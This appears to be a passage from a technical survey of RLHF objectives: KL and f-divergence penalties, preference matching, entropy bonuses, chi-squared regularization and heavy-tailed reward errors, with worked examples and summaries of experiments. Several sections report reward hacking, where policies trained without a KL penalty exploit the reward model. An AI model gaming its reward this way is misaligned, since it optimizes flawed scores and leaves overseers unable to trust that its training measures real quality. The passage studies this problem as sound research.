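The KL penalty also fits this framework if R may differ from answer to answer. It contributes −β · log π + β · log π_ref for each answer. Preference matching requires the first term to have a weight of one and the second to be the same for every answer. The usual objective therefore matches people's choices only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives every possible answer the same probability, which no useful language model does.

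Suppose the reward model captures the 70/30 preference for apples perfectly, and the reference model outputs "apples" 80% of the time. At β = 1, the Boltzmann target multiplies the preference odds of 7 to 3 by the reference odds of 4 to 1, which gives about 90% apples and 10% oranges. If the reference model had favoured oranges 80 to 20, the target would give apples only 37%, although most people prefer them.

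At β = 0.1, the target raises the preference odds to the tenth power before multiplying by the reference odds. Apples then get about 99.995% of the probability and oranges 0.005%. Most of this concentration comes from β, since apples would get 99.98% even if the reference model were evenly split.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferred answer almost disappears. They trace it to the reference model, because an answer with almost no reference probability keeps almost none at β = 1. In the fruit example, a low β alone causes the collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey, instead uses "preference collapse" for reward maximization without any KL penalty.

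The reference model can matter much more for longer responses. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to the same prompt, one often had nearly all of the pair's total probability under the reference model. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much less extreme. Differences in length are a likely cause of the imbalance in reference probabilities, since longer responses are usually less probable. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference model would not remove the reference model's influence.

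### Plain matching on real text

Xiao and colleagues tested preference matching on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from Meta. They trained the models with PPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies.

With the plain entropy bonus, OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step, was 2343.56, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Llama-2-7B was affected much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with the KL penalty.

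This can happen because there are so many possible strings. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Suppose a million of them are good answers and the rest are nonsense. Each good answer would need a reward about 200 higher than a nonsense string's for the good answers together to get half of the probability. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 10 means that people choose the better answer more than 99.99% of the time. Training therefore does little to push a reward model towards a gap of 200, and the training data rarely includes nonsense anyway.

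Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version, which uses the reference model to identify normal text. Responses whose reference probability reaches a cutoff get the entropy bonus, and all others get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. A response's weight in the target is then exp(r) at or above the cutoff and π_ref · exp(r) below it.

The proportions match people's choices only among responses above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2 in the four-answer example, only A and B qualify, and the target is 23% A, 62% B, 6% C and 8% D. D, the best answer, gets less than the 19% it has under the Boltzmann target at β = 1, because it is too rare to meet the cutoff.

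Xiao and colleagues measured success by generating pairs of responses and computing the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The table shows the two comparisons they emphasize, with the best of three cutoffs for each.

| Training | Divergence from reward model's preferences | Average length in tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
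| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching, β = 1 | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching, β = 0.1 | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

In these experiments, β divides the reward for both methods. The divergence fell by 29% and 41%, but the remaining mismatch is large. If the reward model scored two responses equally and the language model gave one of them all the probability, the divergence would be 0.69. Llama's average divergence after conditional matching is more than twice that.

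Responses also became about twice as long, and entropy fell even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cutoff may concentrate the model on responses whose probability exceeds it. The cutoffs in these experiments ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and a hundred-token response almost never has a probability that high, so the implementation presumably applied the cutoff to single tokens, while the theorem is about whole responses.

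### Separate weights for variety and closeness

A developer can also keep the reference model but give it less influence. RLHF gives the KL penalty's entropy term and its reference log-probability term (the cross-entropy term) the same weight, β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give them separate weights:

E[r(x,y)] + α · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)].

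They call the method Soft Preference Learning. When α equals β, it is ordinary RLHF.

The target follows from the result for entropy bonuses. The two expectations combine into the average of a single modified reward, r + β · log π_ref. An entropy bonus of weight α makes the optimal policy proportional to the exponential of that reward divided by α, so

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α).

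The derivation in the paper's appendix has a sign error in its intermediate lines but reaches the correct formula. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives preference matching. Z still cancels when rewards are subtracted, so developers can train towards this target with a loss like DPO's.

Here are the proportions for the fruit example with β fixed at 0.1, the value Slocum and colleagues use.

| Entropy weight α | Apples | Oranges |
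|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 72.8% | 27.2% |

Even at α = 1, the proportions are not exactly 70/30, because the target odds still include the reference odds raised to the power 0.1. This factor can be large for long responses. If the reference model makes one response e^50 times as likely as another, the factor is e^5, or about 150, before the reward is taken into account.

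The target is also the Boltzmann target raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This flattens the distribution over whole responses without changing their ranking by probability. A chatbot's ordinary temperature setting instead flattens the distribution over tokens at each step, which can quickly damage long text. If a higher setting raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1% at each step, the chance of at least one such token in a 100-token response rises from about 10% to 63%.

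Slocum and colleagues compared the two kinds of flattening on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they trained on HH-RLHF with either DPO or their own method. They paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature in all nine pairs. In six of the nine, it also beat every sampling method they tried, including those that exclude unlikely tokens.

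They also trained a related model and tested it on mathematics problems with up to 128 attempts each. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's result with 84. With the entropy weight they used, 1.2 times β, the target would still give apples a probability of 99.97%. The experiment therefore supports slightly more varied problem-solving but doesn't test proportional representation.

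The results were best somewhere between α = β and α = 1, and quality declined as α grew further. At the highest setting, α was 11 times β, yet the responses were never mostly nonsense. This suggests that training did not reach its target. Suppose 30,000 unsuitable tokens each have a reference probability of one in ten million at some point in a response. Raising these probabilities to the power 1/11 gives weights that add up to about 6,900, whereas a sensible token's weight cannot exceed 1. Responses drawn from the exact target would therefore be full of nonsense unless the reward fell by almost 10 for each such token. Training on a fixed set of readable responses probably kept the model from giving these tokens as much probability as the target does.

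### Entropy bonuses without a reference model

In RLHF proper, the model generates new responses throughout training, so it no longer has that protection. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested what happens when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty there. They had a reason to expect success. SimPO, an effective method that trains on fixed comparisons without a reference model, follows from the maximum-entropy objective in the same way that DPO follows from the KL-penalized one. (SimPO also adds a correction for length and a required margin between the better and worse response, which the derivation doesn't supply.)

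They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results against human-written summaries. Training with a KL penalty worked well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but all the entropy-only runs at that rate soon began to exploit the reward model.

Lowering the learning rate tenfold made training stable for the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. But the 1-billion-parameter model did equally well with an entropy weight of zero, so it did not need the entropy bonus to stay stable. The model with 2.8 billion parameters did not improve on its starting point with any of the six entropy weights, even at half the reduced learning rate.

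Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when a policy drifts from the reference model. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus doesn't, because it rewards a response more as the policy makes that response less likely, even if the response is nonsense. In their runs, rising entropy accompanied reward hacking. Penalizing entropy instead prevented reward hacking in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

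These experiments used one task and one random seed per setting, so the odd failure of the middle-sized model may be partly due to chance. They also did not train the models to match the proportions in which people choose. To keep the model from increasing its bonus by writing more, Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the response's length. For 50-token summaries, a weight of 1 then works like a weight of 0.02 on the undivided term, which makes the target far more concentrated than the preference-matching target. The results show that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for the KL penalty's protection, but they do not show whether the matching target is desirable.

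### Disagreement, mistakes and correct answers

Preference matching aims to reproduce every split in the comparisons, whether it reflects differences in taste or mistakes. Suppose labellers choose one summary over another 80% of the time. It may be that 20% of them prefer the second summary, or that they all think the first is better but each picks the wrong one by mistake one time in five. With one judgement per labeller, the data look the same in both cases. Matching gives the second summary 20% of the pair's probability either way, so it may be reproducing mistakes rather than representing a minority.

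Asking the same labellers again would help to distinguish differences in taste from random errors. People with stable tastes would repeat their choices, while people making independent errors 20% of the time would give the same answer both times only 68% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate between labellers in HH-RLHF and cite work that attributes much of it to random error. They suggest this as one reason performance fell at high entropy weights. When disagreement comes from error, overweighting the majority removes noise. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split between two answers that are equally likely under the reference model becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%, which is a good result if the 20% were mistakes.

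The problem is clearer with factual questions. If labellers prefer the correct sum to a plausible wrong one 90% of the time, a matching policy will give the wrong sum 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to match preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinions or preferences.

Their objective does not enforce the restriction, so somebody has to sort the prompts, and many questions involve both values and evidence. Slocum and colleagues open with an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Those answers differ partly because people value different things and partly because they disagree about what the policies would do, which is a matter of evidence.

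Even when the question is purely one of taste, matching can serve individual users worse than always giving the majority answer. Suppose each user wants the fruit they would choose themselves, and the model has no information about them. If it always answers "apples", it satisfies the 70% who prefer apples. If it matches the population's proportions, it satisfies 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²). The case for matching depends on its effects across many conversations. Slocum and colleagues worry that a widely used model that always repeats the majority view will reinforce that view.

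The example Xiao and colleagues give does not require a model to match the proportions in which people choose. In it, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and customers might favour the vegan dish by 90 to 10 or the meat dish by 80 to 20. A model that always named the more popular dish would lead the chain to the right choice in both cases. If the chain needed the percentages, an answer that stated them would be more useful than a single random recommendation.

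### Counting answers instead of wordings

A policy assigns probability to exact strings, so preference matching gives each wording of an answer its own share. Suppose a model can recommend apples in one way and oranges in twenty equally good ways, and people choose the apple wording over each orange wording 70% of the time. If each orange wording has a weight of 1, the apple wording has a weight of 7/3, so the matching policy recommends oranges about 90% of the time.

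This is the flaw that LESS corrects in models of human choice. The Boltzmann target avoids it by keeping the reference model.

The flaw also favours long answers, which have more possible wordings. If each sentence has 20 good versions, a three-sentence answer has 8,000 wordings and a one-sentence answer has 20. The longer answer then gets 400 times as much total probability at equal reward, an advantage equivalent to a reward gap of 6. This could partly explain why responses became so much longer in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues.

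Their measure of success has a related weakness, because it also compares exact strings. A model could say "Apples." 70% of the time and otherwise recommend oranges in one of a thousand equally likely wordings. Its recommendations would match the population exactly. But when "Apples." is compared with any one orange wording, it has more than 99.9% of the pair's probability, so the measure shows a mismatch.

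The remedy is to set proportions for answers and leave the wording to the reference model. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, provide a framework for this. They developed it mainly for reasoning problems, where many chains of reasoning lead to the same final answer. A fixed rule E extracts the answer z = E(y) from each text y, and the probability of an answer is the total over all its texts:

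ν(z) = Σ π(y), summed over every y with E(y) = z.

Training then minimizes R(ν) + β · KL(π‖π_ref), where R is now a penalty on ν, the distribution of answers. A developer can choose R to reward correct answers, encourage varied answers or require ν to belong to a permitted set.

Nobody can compute the sum over all texts for a real model, so Mohri and colleagues rewrite the problem as a game between the policy and a second distribution over answers, q. They prove that the game's equilibrium solves the original problem when R is convex. For any fixed q, the best policy is

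π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · q(E(y)|x).

Every wording of an answer has the same multiplier, so wordings keep their reference proportions and extra paraphrases bring no extra share.

The final distribution of answers depends on the reference model as well as the multiplier q. If q were 70% apples and 30% oranges and the reference model's split were 80/20, the policy would output "apples" 90% of the time, as the Boltzmann target does at β = 1. With an ordinary reward that depends only on the answer, the solution of the game is exactly the Boltzmann target, with q proportional to exp(r/β). To get a 70/30 output, a developer can make 70/30 the only permitted distribution of answers. The required q is then about 37% apples and 63% oranges, which compensates for the reference model's 80/20 split.

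The language-model experiments in *Distributional Alignment Games* test a different use of the algorithm, in which training rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 3 to 9 percentage points in three models of about 3 billion parameters. This result is encouraging for the algorithm, but it doesn't show that training can make a model's opinions match chosen proportions.

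The method needs a way to decide which texts give the same answer. This is easy when the answer is a fruit or a multiple-choice option, and much harder when it is a page of advice. Mohri and colleagues propose a version that compares pairs of texts, for use when there is no exact answer to extract.

The choice of categories also affects the proportions if the proportions still come from the reward model. If the extraction rule counts navel oranges and blood oranges as separate answers, each with the reward that oranges had before, the formula for choice probabilities gives apples 54% instead of 70%. Counting people's choices over a fixed list of options avoids this, because splitting oranges into two kinds divides the 30% who chose oranges and leaves apples at 70%.

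## Other penalties give other curves

The exponential in the Boltzmann target comes from the KL penalty, and KL divergence belongs to a large family of distances called f-divergences. Each one measures how far a policy has moved from the reference by

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Here u is the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies an answer's probability, and f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, the ordinary penalty. Setting f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = ½(u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

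### From the penalty to the target

Suppose a developer gives an answer slightly more probability. The average reward rises in proportion to r(y), and the penalty rises in proportion to β · f'(u(y)), where f' is the derivative of f. So f' works as a marginal price. At the optimum, the reward minus this price must be the same number, λ, for every answer the policy uses, because otherwise moving probability between two answers would raise the score:

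r(y) − β · f'(u(y)) = λ.

Solving for the policy gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f')⁻¹( (r(x,y) − λ)/β ),

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Some penalties have a finite price at u = 0. An answer whose reward is below λ + β · f'(0) then isn't worth even its first sliver of probability, and the target gives it zero.

With reverse KL, λ can be pulled out of the formula as the factor 1/Z, because the exponential of a difference is a quotient. With other penalties, λ can't be factored out this way. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) first writes every target with a factor of 1/Z, which is correct only for reverse KL, but its method relies on the version with λ.

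Writing v for (r − λ)/β, the main cases are these:

| Penalty | f(u) | Marginal price f'(u) | Factor u in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | 1 + v, or 0 if that is negative |
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | exp(v − 1) |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −1/v, which is β/(λ − r) |
| α-divergence | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α)/(α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | (1 − αv)^(−1/α) |

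The α-divergence includes the other three, up to constants that λ absorbs. Setting α to −1 gives the straight line of chi-squared, letting α approach 0 gives the exponential, and setting α to 1 gives forward KL. Values in between make the factor a power, such as (1 + v/2)² at α = −0.5 and 1/(1 − v/2)² at α = 0.5. Physicists call this family of curves the Tsallis q-exponential, which generalizes Boltzmann's exponential.

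### The four answers under each penalty

The chi-squared target is easy to compute by hand. If no answer's probability is cut to zero, λ equals the reference policy's average reward, 0.45. At β = 1, D's probability is multiplied by 1 + 2 − 0.45 = 2.55, so it rises from 0.05 to 0.128. At β = 0.25, the same formula would multiply A's probability by −0.8, so A gets zero, and λ has to rise to 0.75 for the other three probabilities to sum to one.

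| Penalty | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.330 | 0.388 | 0.155 | 0.128 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.142 | 0.192 |
| α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.298 | 0.297 | 0.119 | 0.286 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.283 | 0.223 | 0.089 | 0.406 |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Reverse KL | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.883 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.897 |
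| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.025 | 0.839 |

These penalties give nearly the same result when β is large. At β = 10, chi-squared, reverse KL and forward KL all give D 5.8% or 5.9%. Their results diverge only when the policy moves far from the reference, and then the same β no longer corresponds to the same penalty strength.

Comparing targets with the same average reward is fairer. Chi-squared at β = 0.25 averages 1.3. Reverse KL reaches that average at a β of about 0.54 and gives A 12%, B 33%, C 13% and D 42%. Forward KL reaches it at about 0.77 and gives A 22%, B 18%, C 7% and D 52%. Chi-squared reaches this average by dropping the bad answer and using the common good one, while forward KL puts more probability on the best answer but still often gives the bad one.

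Any target with the same support as the reference policy is a Boltzmann target for some reward, so changing the penalty is equivalent to transforming the reward before exponentiating it. D's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than A's. At β = 1, the chi-squared target is the one the ordinary formula would give if those gaps were 0.50 and 1.04. For forward KL, they would be 2.21 and 0.64. A developer who changes the penalty needs a reason to distort the reward in one of these ways.

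Every penalty in the table except reverse KL also makes the odds between two answers depend on the other answers. If D's reward rose from 2 to 4 with A and B unchanged, the chi-squared target at β = 1 would change B's odds against A from 1.17 to 1.34. Under reverse KL's exponential, those odds would stay at 1.13.

### Why a forward KL penalty doesn't cover all good answers

People often call forward KL "mass-covering", and some researchers have tried it as a penalty in the hope of more varied output. The term describes what happens when an overly simple model is fitted to a target. In a penalty, the distribution to be covered is π_ref, so the policy must keep some probability on every answer the reference model can produce, good or bad. At both temperatures in the table, forward KL leaves A, the worst answer, more common than B.

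GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to a forward KL fit to any fixed target. They also show that answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, as they do under reverse KL, so B stays two and a half times as likely as C. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring answer, D, still gets nearly all the probability, reaching 99.4% at β = 0.01.

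When two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, forward KL with β = 0.001 makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other, while reverse KL makes it e^100 times as likely. Chi-squared is the harshest of the three in this case, since it gives the worse answer zero probability whenever the reward gap exceeds 2β.

The drawback of forward KL is that its marginal penalty, −1/u, stays negative however large u becomes. Suppose a fifth answer is gibberish, with a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 5. At β = 1, the answer's probability is 0.008% under the exponential target, 0.0006% under chi-squared, and 78% under forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a forward KL penalty can even give probability to answers that the reference model never produces, which reverse KL rules out.

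### DPO with other penalties

Wang and colleagues showed that DPO's shortcut works for many of these penalties. The condition for the optimum gives r = β · f'(u) + λ, where λ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels just as β · log Z does in DPO. Their loss, f-DPO, replaces β · log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with β · f'(π/π_ref).

The method requires the marginal penalty to approach negative infinity as u approaches 0, so that every answer keeps a nonzero probability. For an answer with zero probability, the optimality condition becomes an inequality and no longer determines the reward. Reverse KL, forward KL, the α-divergences between them and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (which compares each policy with the average of the two) meet this requirement, but chi-squared does not.

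Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH comparisons and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the labellers' choices. The last column is the share of two-word sequences in the output that are distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
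| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

They read this as a trade-off that developers can tune. But random guessing would score 50%, so the forward KL model had learned little from the comparisons, and its responses may be varied simply because training had changed it little. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by a single comparison, and forward KL is not clearly better than guessing. To show that another penalty gives more variety at the same quality, the experiment would have to tune β separately for each penalty.

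Some of the variety could come from the targets themselves. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, the exponential target gives D a probability of 99.97%, while the forward KL target gives D 93.5% and A, the next most likely answer, 3%.

In a second experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest. All the f-DPO versions achieved higher reward at a given divergence than PPO with the same penalties. PPO was unstable with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty subtracted from the reward, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than reverse KL, which made the values PPO trains on hard to estimate.

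Wang and colleagues also prove that a model close to a well-calibrated one must be fairly well calibrated. For KL divergence, calibration error can grow by at most 2√(2·KL). Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 1/8. Even the mild β = 1 Boltzmann target in the four-answer example has a divergence of 0.227. The paper's measurements are more useful here than the theorem. Calibration error grew during training, and a larger β limited the growth.

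Shah and colleagues (2025) also found that reverse KL gave more accurate models than a forward KL penalty applied to each token, but they did not measure variety.

### Chi-squared as a guard against reward errors

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a reason for preferring chi-squared that has nothing to do with variety. A reward model learns from answers the reference model produces, so it may be wrong about answers that model rarely gives. Let e(y) be the error on answer y. The average size of the error on a new policy's answers is

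Σ π·|e| = Σ π_ref · u · |e| ≤ √(Σ π_ref · u²) · √(Σ π_ref · e²).

The last factor is the typical error on the reference model's own answers, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The factor before it limits how much that error can grow when the policy changes. It equals √(1 + 2χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. For the policy that always answers D, it is √20, or about 4.5. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy from moving to answers whose measured reward could be badly wrong. KL divergence gives no comparable bound on how much the error can grow.

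Their method, χPO, is a version of DPO. Since pure chi-squared fails the f-DPO condition, they add the two penalties together, β · χ² + β · KL. The combined price is

φ(u) = u + log u.

The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero. Its weight can be any smaller positive number without weakening the theory. The χPO loss replaces DPO's log(π/π_ref) with φ(π/π_ref). It also clips the difference between the two responses' φ values, because the probability ratio can become very large for a long response.

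When u is small, the logarithm dominates φ and the target behaves like an exponential. When u is large, the linear term dominates and the target grows roughly in a straight line. If rewards span a range R, the target can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. In the four-answer example at β = 0.25, those limits are 9 and 2,981. The χPO target is 11% A, 46% B, 19% C and 24% D.

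An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect with 100 comparisons. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each come up 0.5% of the time, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. All other answers have a reward of 0. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison. The learner then can't tell from the data which one is good, and may choose the reward function that swaps their rewards.

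At β = 0.1, the exponential target for this mistaken reward gives the bad rare answer 60% of the probability. Its true average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. The χPO target gives the bad answer 3% and averages 0.47. With a larger β, the exponential target can average up to 0.42, so most of the difference at 100 comparisons comes from tuning. Huang and colleagues prove that the choice of penalty matters more with more data, because χPO's shortfall from the safe answer shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n comparisons, while the KL version's shrinks far more slowly even with the best β.

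### What the guarantee assumes

The general theorem bounds how far χPO's true reward can fall below that of any comparison policy π. With β tuned for π, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of preference comparisons and C = Σ π²/π_ref is larger when the reference model's answers cover π less well. C is 4 for "always B" and 20 for "always D", so getting the same bound for "always D" takes five times as many comparisons. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the learner could have chosen, even when π is well covered.

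The theorem assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model generated the compared answers, and that the model being trained can represent the χPO target. It also assumes bounded rewards, which excludes heavy-tailed reward errors. The constant contains e^(2R), which is about 55 when rewards span 2 units, as in the four-answer example. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, or about 3,000. Huang and colleagues attribute the factor to the Bradley–Terry model. They don't know how to find the best β from data.

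The experiment tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model writing the summaries and GPT-4o judging them. The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat a baseline, averaged over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
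| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the best setting for each method, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the error of one to two points. The benefit of χPO is that it is more robust to a β that is too small or a run that is too long. For small changes to the policy, the combined penalty is twice as strong as KL at the same β, but this can't account for the whole result, because after four epochs χPO at β = 0.005 still beat DPO at β = 0.05. The evidence comes from one small model on one task, and the experiment did not measure variety.

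When the Boltzmann target is learned by trial and error, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A second theoretical result, in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), establishes the same rate for every penalty that meets the f-DPO condition, so this rate is not a reason to prefer the exponential. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

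The penalties differ in a constant, which is the largest value of 1/(u · f''(u)) that any target in the class reaches. For reverse KL it is 1, and for the combined chi-squared and KL penalty it is below 1. For forward KL it is the largest factor by which the target multiplies any answer's probability, about 17 in the four-answer example at β = 0.25. Each penalty's regret is measured against that penalty's own optimum, so the theorem can't show which optimum is best.

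### Fitting a fixed target with another divergence

An f-divergence can also serve as the training loss without changing the target. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) fix a target p, which may be a filter, a Boltzmann distribution or a distribution with required proportions, and then train the model to minimize D_f(π‖p). As with the two KL divergences, the choice of f changes the optimum only if the model can't represent p.

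The f-DPG method samples answers from the current model and reinforces each in proportion to −f'(π/p), where π is the model's probability for the answer and p is the target's. If the target probability is 100 times the model's, the sample's weight is 100 under forward KL but only log(101/2), or 3.9, under Jensen–Shannon. When the model gives an answer far too often, the Jensen–Shannon weight never falls below −0.69, while the reverse KL weight has no lower limit. Less extreme weights reduce the noise from a few unusual samples.

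Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles. None was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often did much better than forward KL, even when they scored the results by forward KL. A model that had fully minimized forward KL would score at least as well on that measure as any other model of the same kind, so the forward KL runs must have stopped short of their optimum, and Jensen–Shannon's advantage came from how training progressed. Choosing a good divergence still helped as they increased model size from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

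In f-DPG, "Jensen–Shannon works better" means that training gets closer to a distribution chosen in advance, whereas in f-DPO, switching to Jensen–Shannon changes the distribution a perfectly trained model would have. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses f-divergences to compare two distributions, estimating the divergence between one of high-reward answers and one of low-reward answers.

### What changing the penalty leaves in place

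Xiao and colleagues argue that no f-divergence penalty removes the reference model's bias, even with a perfect reward model. Their formula leaves out λ, but their conclusion also follows from the correct formula. Two answers with equal rewards have the same factor u, so if the target gives them nonzero probability, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model.

Changing the penalty helps little in the fruit example, where 70% of people prefer apples and preference matching aims for that same share. If the reference model says "apples" 20% of the time, the target at β = 1 gives apples 37% with reverse KL, 34% with chi-squared and 40% with forward KL. If the reference model says "apples" 80% of the time, the shares are 90%, 94% and 89%, respectively. With an evenly split reference model, reverse KL gives exactly 70%, chi-squared gives 71% and forward KL gives 68%.

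Xiao and colleagues also claim that preference collapse occurs under every f-divergence, because an answer the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. Forward KL can be an exception. If the reference model always output "oranges", a forward KL penalty with β = 0.5 would give "apples" a probability of 41%. But forward KL can raise only the highest-reward answer from zero, so an answer preferred by a minority would stay at zero if the reference model never gave it.

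Changing the reference model addresses the bias more directly. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the case where the penalty is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from several models. The target is the usual exponential tilt, applied to the normalized weighted geometric mean of those models. If two equally weighted reference models output "apples" 80% and 20% of the time, their mean is evenly split, and the target at β = 1 is 70% apples. The biases cancel here only because they are exactly opposite, and if both models favoured oranges, their mean would too.

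None of these penalties can recover information that the reward has lost. If two groups want opposite answers, a single reward model still assigns one number to each answer, and the target depends only on those numbers and the reference model. Changing f alters how strongly the policy follows the combined score, but that score doesn't include which group wanted which answer.

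## Targets that limit the damage from a mistaken reward

A reward model's scores are estimates, and the exponential in the Boltzmann target magnifies their errors. Overrating an answer by e multiplies its weight by exp(e/β). An error of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 at β = 1, by 55 at β = 0.25 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The gibberish answer added earlier to the four-answer example has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 5. Under the Boltzmann target, it stays rare at β = 1 but gets 74% of the probability at β = 0.25. A chi-squared penalty reduces this problem by replacing the exponential with a curve that grows more slowly. Other proposals limit how much any score, right or wrong, can raise an answer's probability.

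### Errors with light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty is enough protection against a mistaken reward. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X is the reward model's error.

In the most favourable case, the error is independent of quality and very large values of either are extremely rare. The weight then splits into two factors, exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so quality has the same distribution under the target as it would with a perfect reward model. If quality and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the target at β = 0.25 raises the average of each by 4. Developers would measure a gain of 8, but only half of it would be an improvement in quality. As β shrinks, average quality rises without limit, which Kwa and colleagues state as a theorem. Their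 proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but this factorization proves the result whenever Z is finite at every β.

They warn about heavy-tailed errors. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, exp(t·x) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Power laws have this property. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z is infinite at every β, so the Boltzmann target doesn't exist.

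Their main theorem covers a measured reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference policy but has a finite average. For any M, however large, and any positive ε, however small, some policy has an average measured reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but not that the error is independent of quality.

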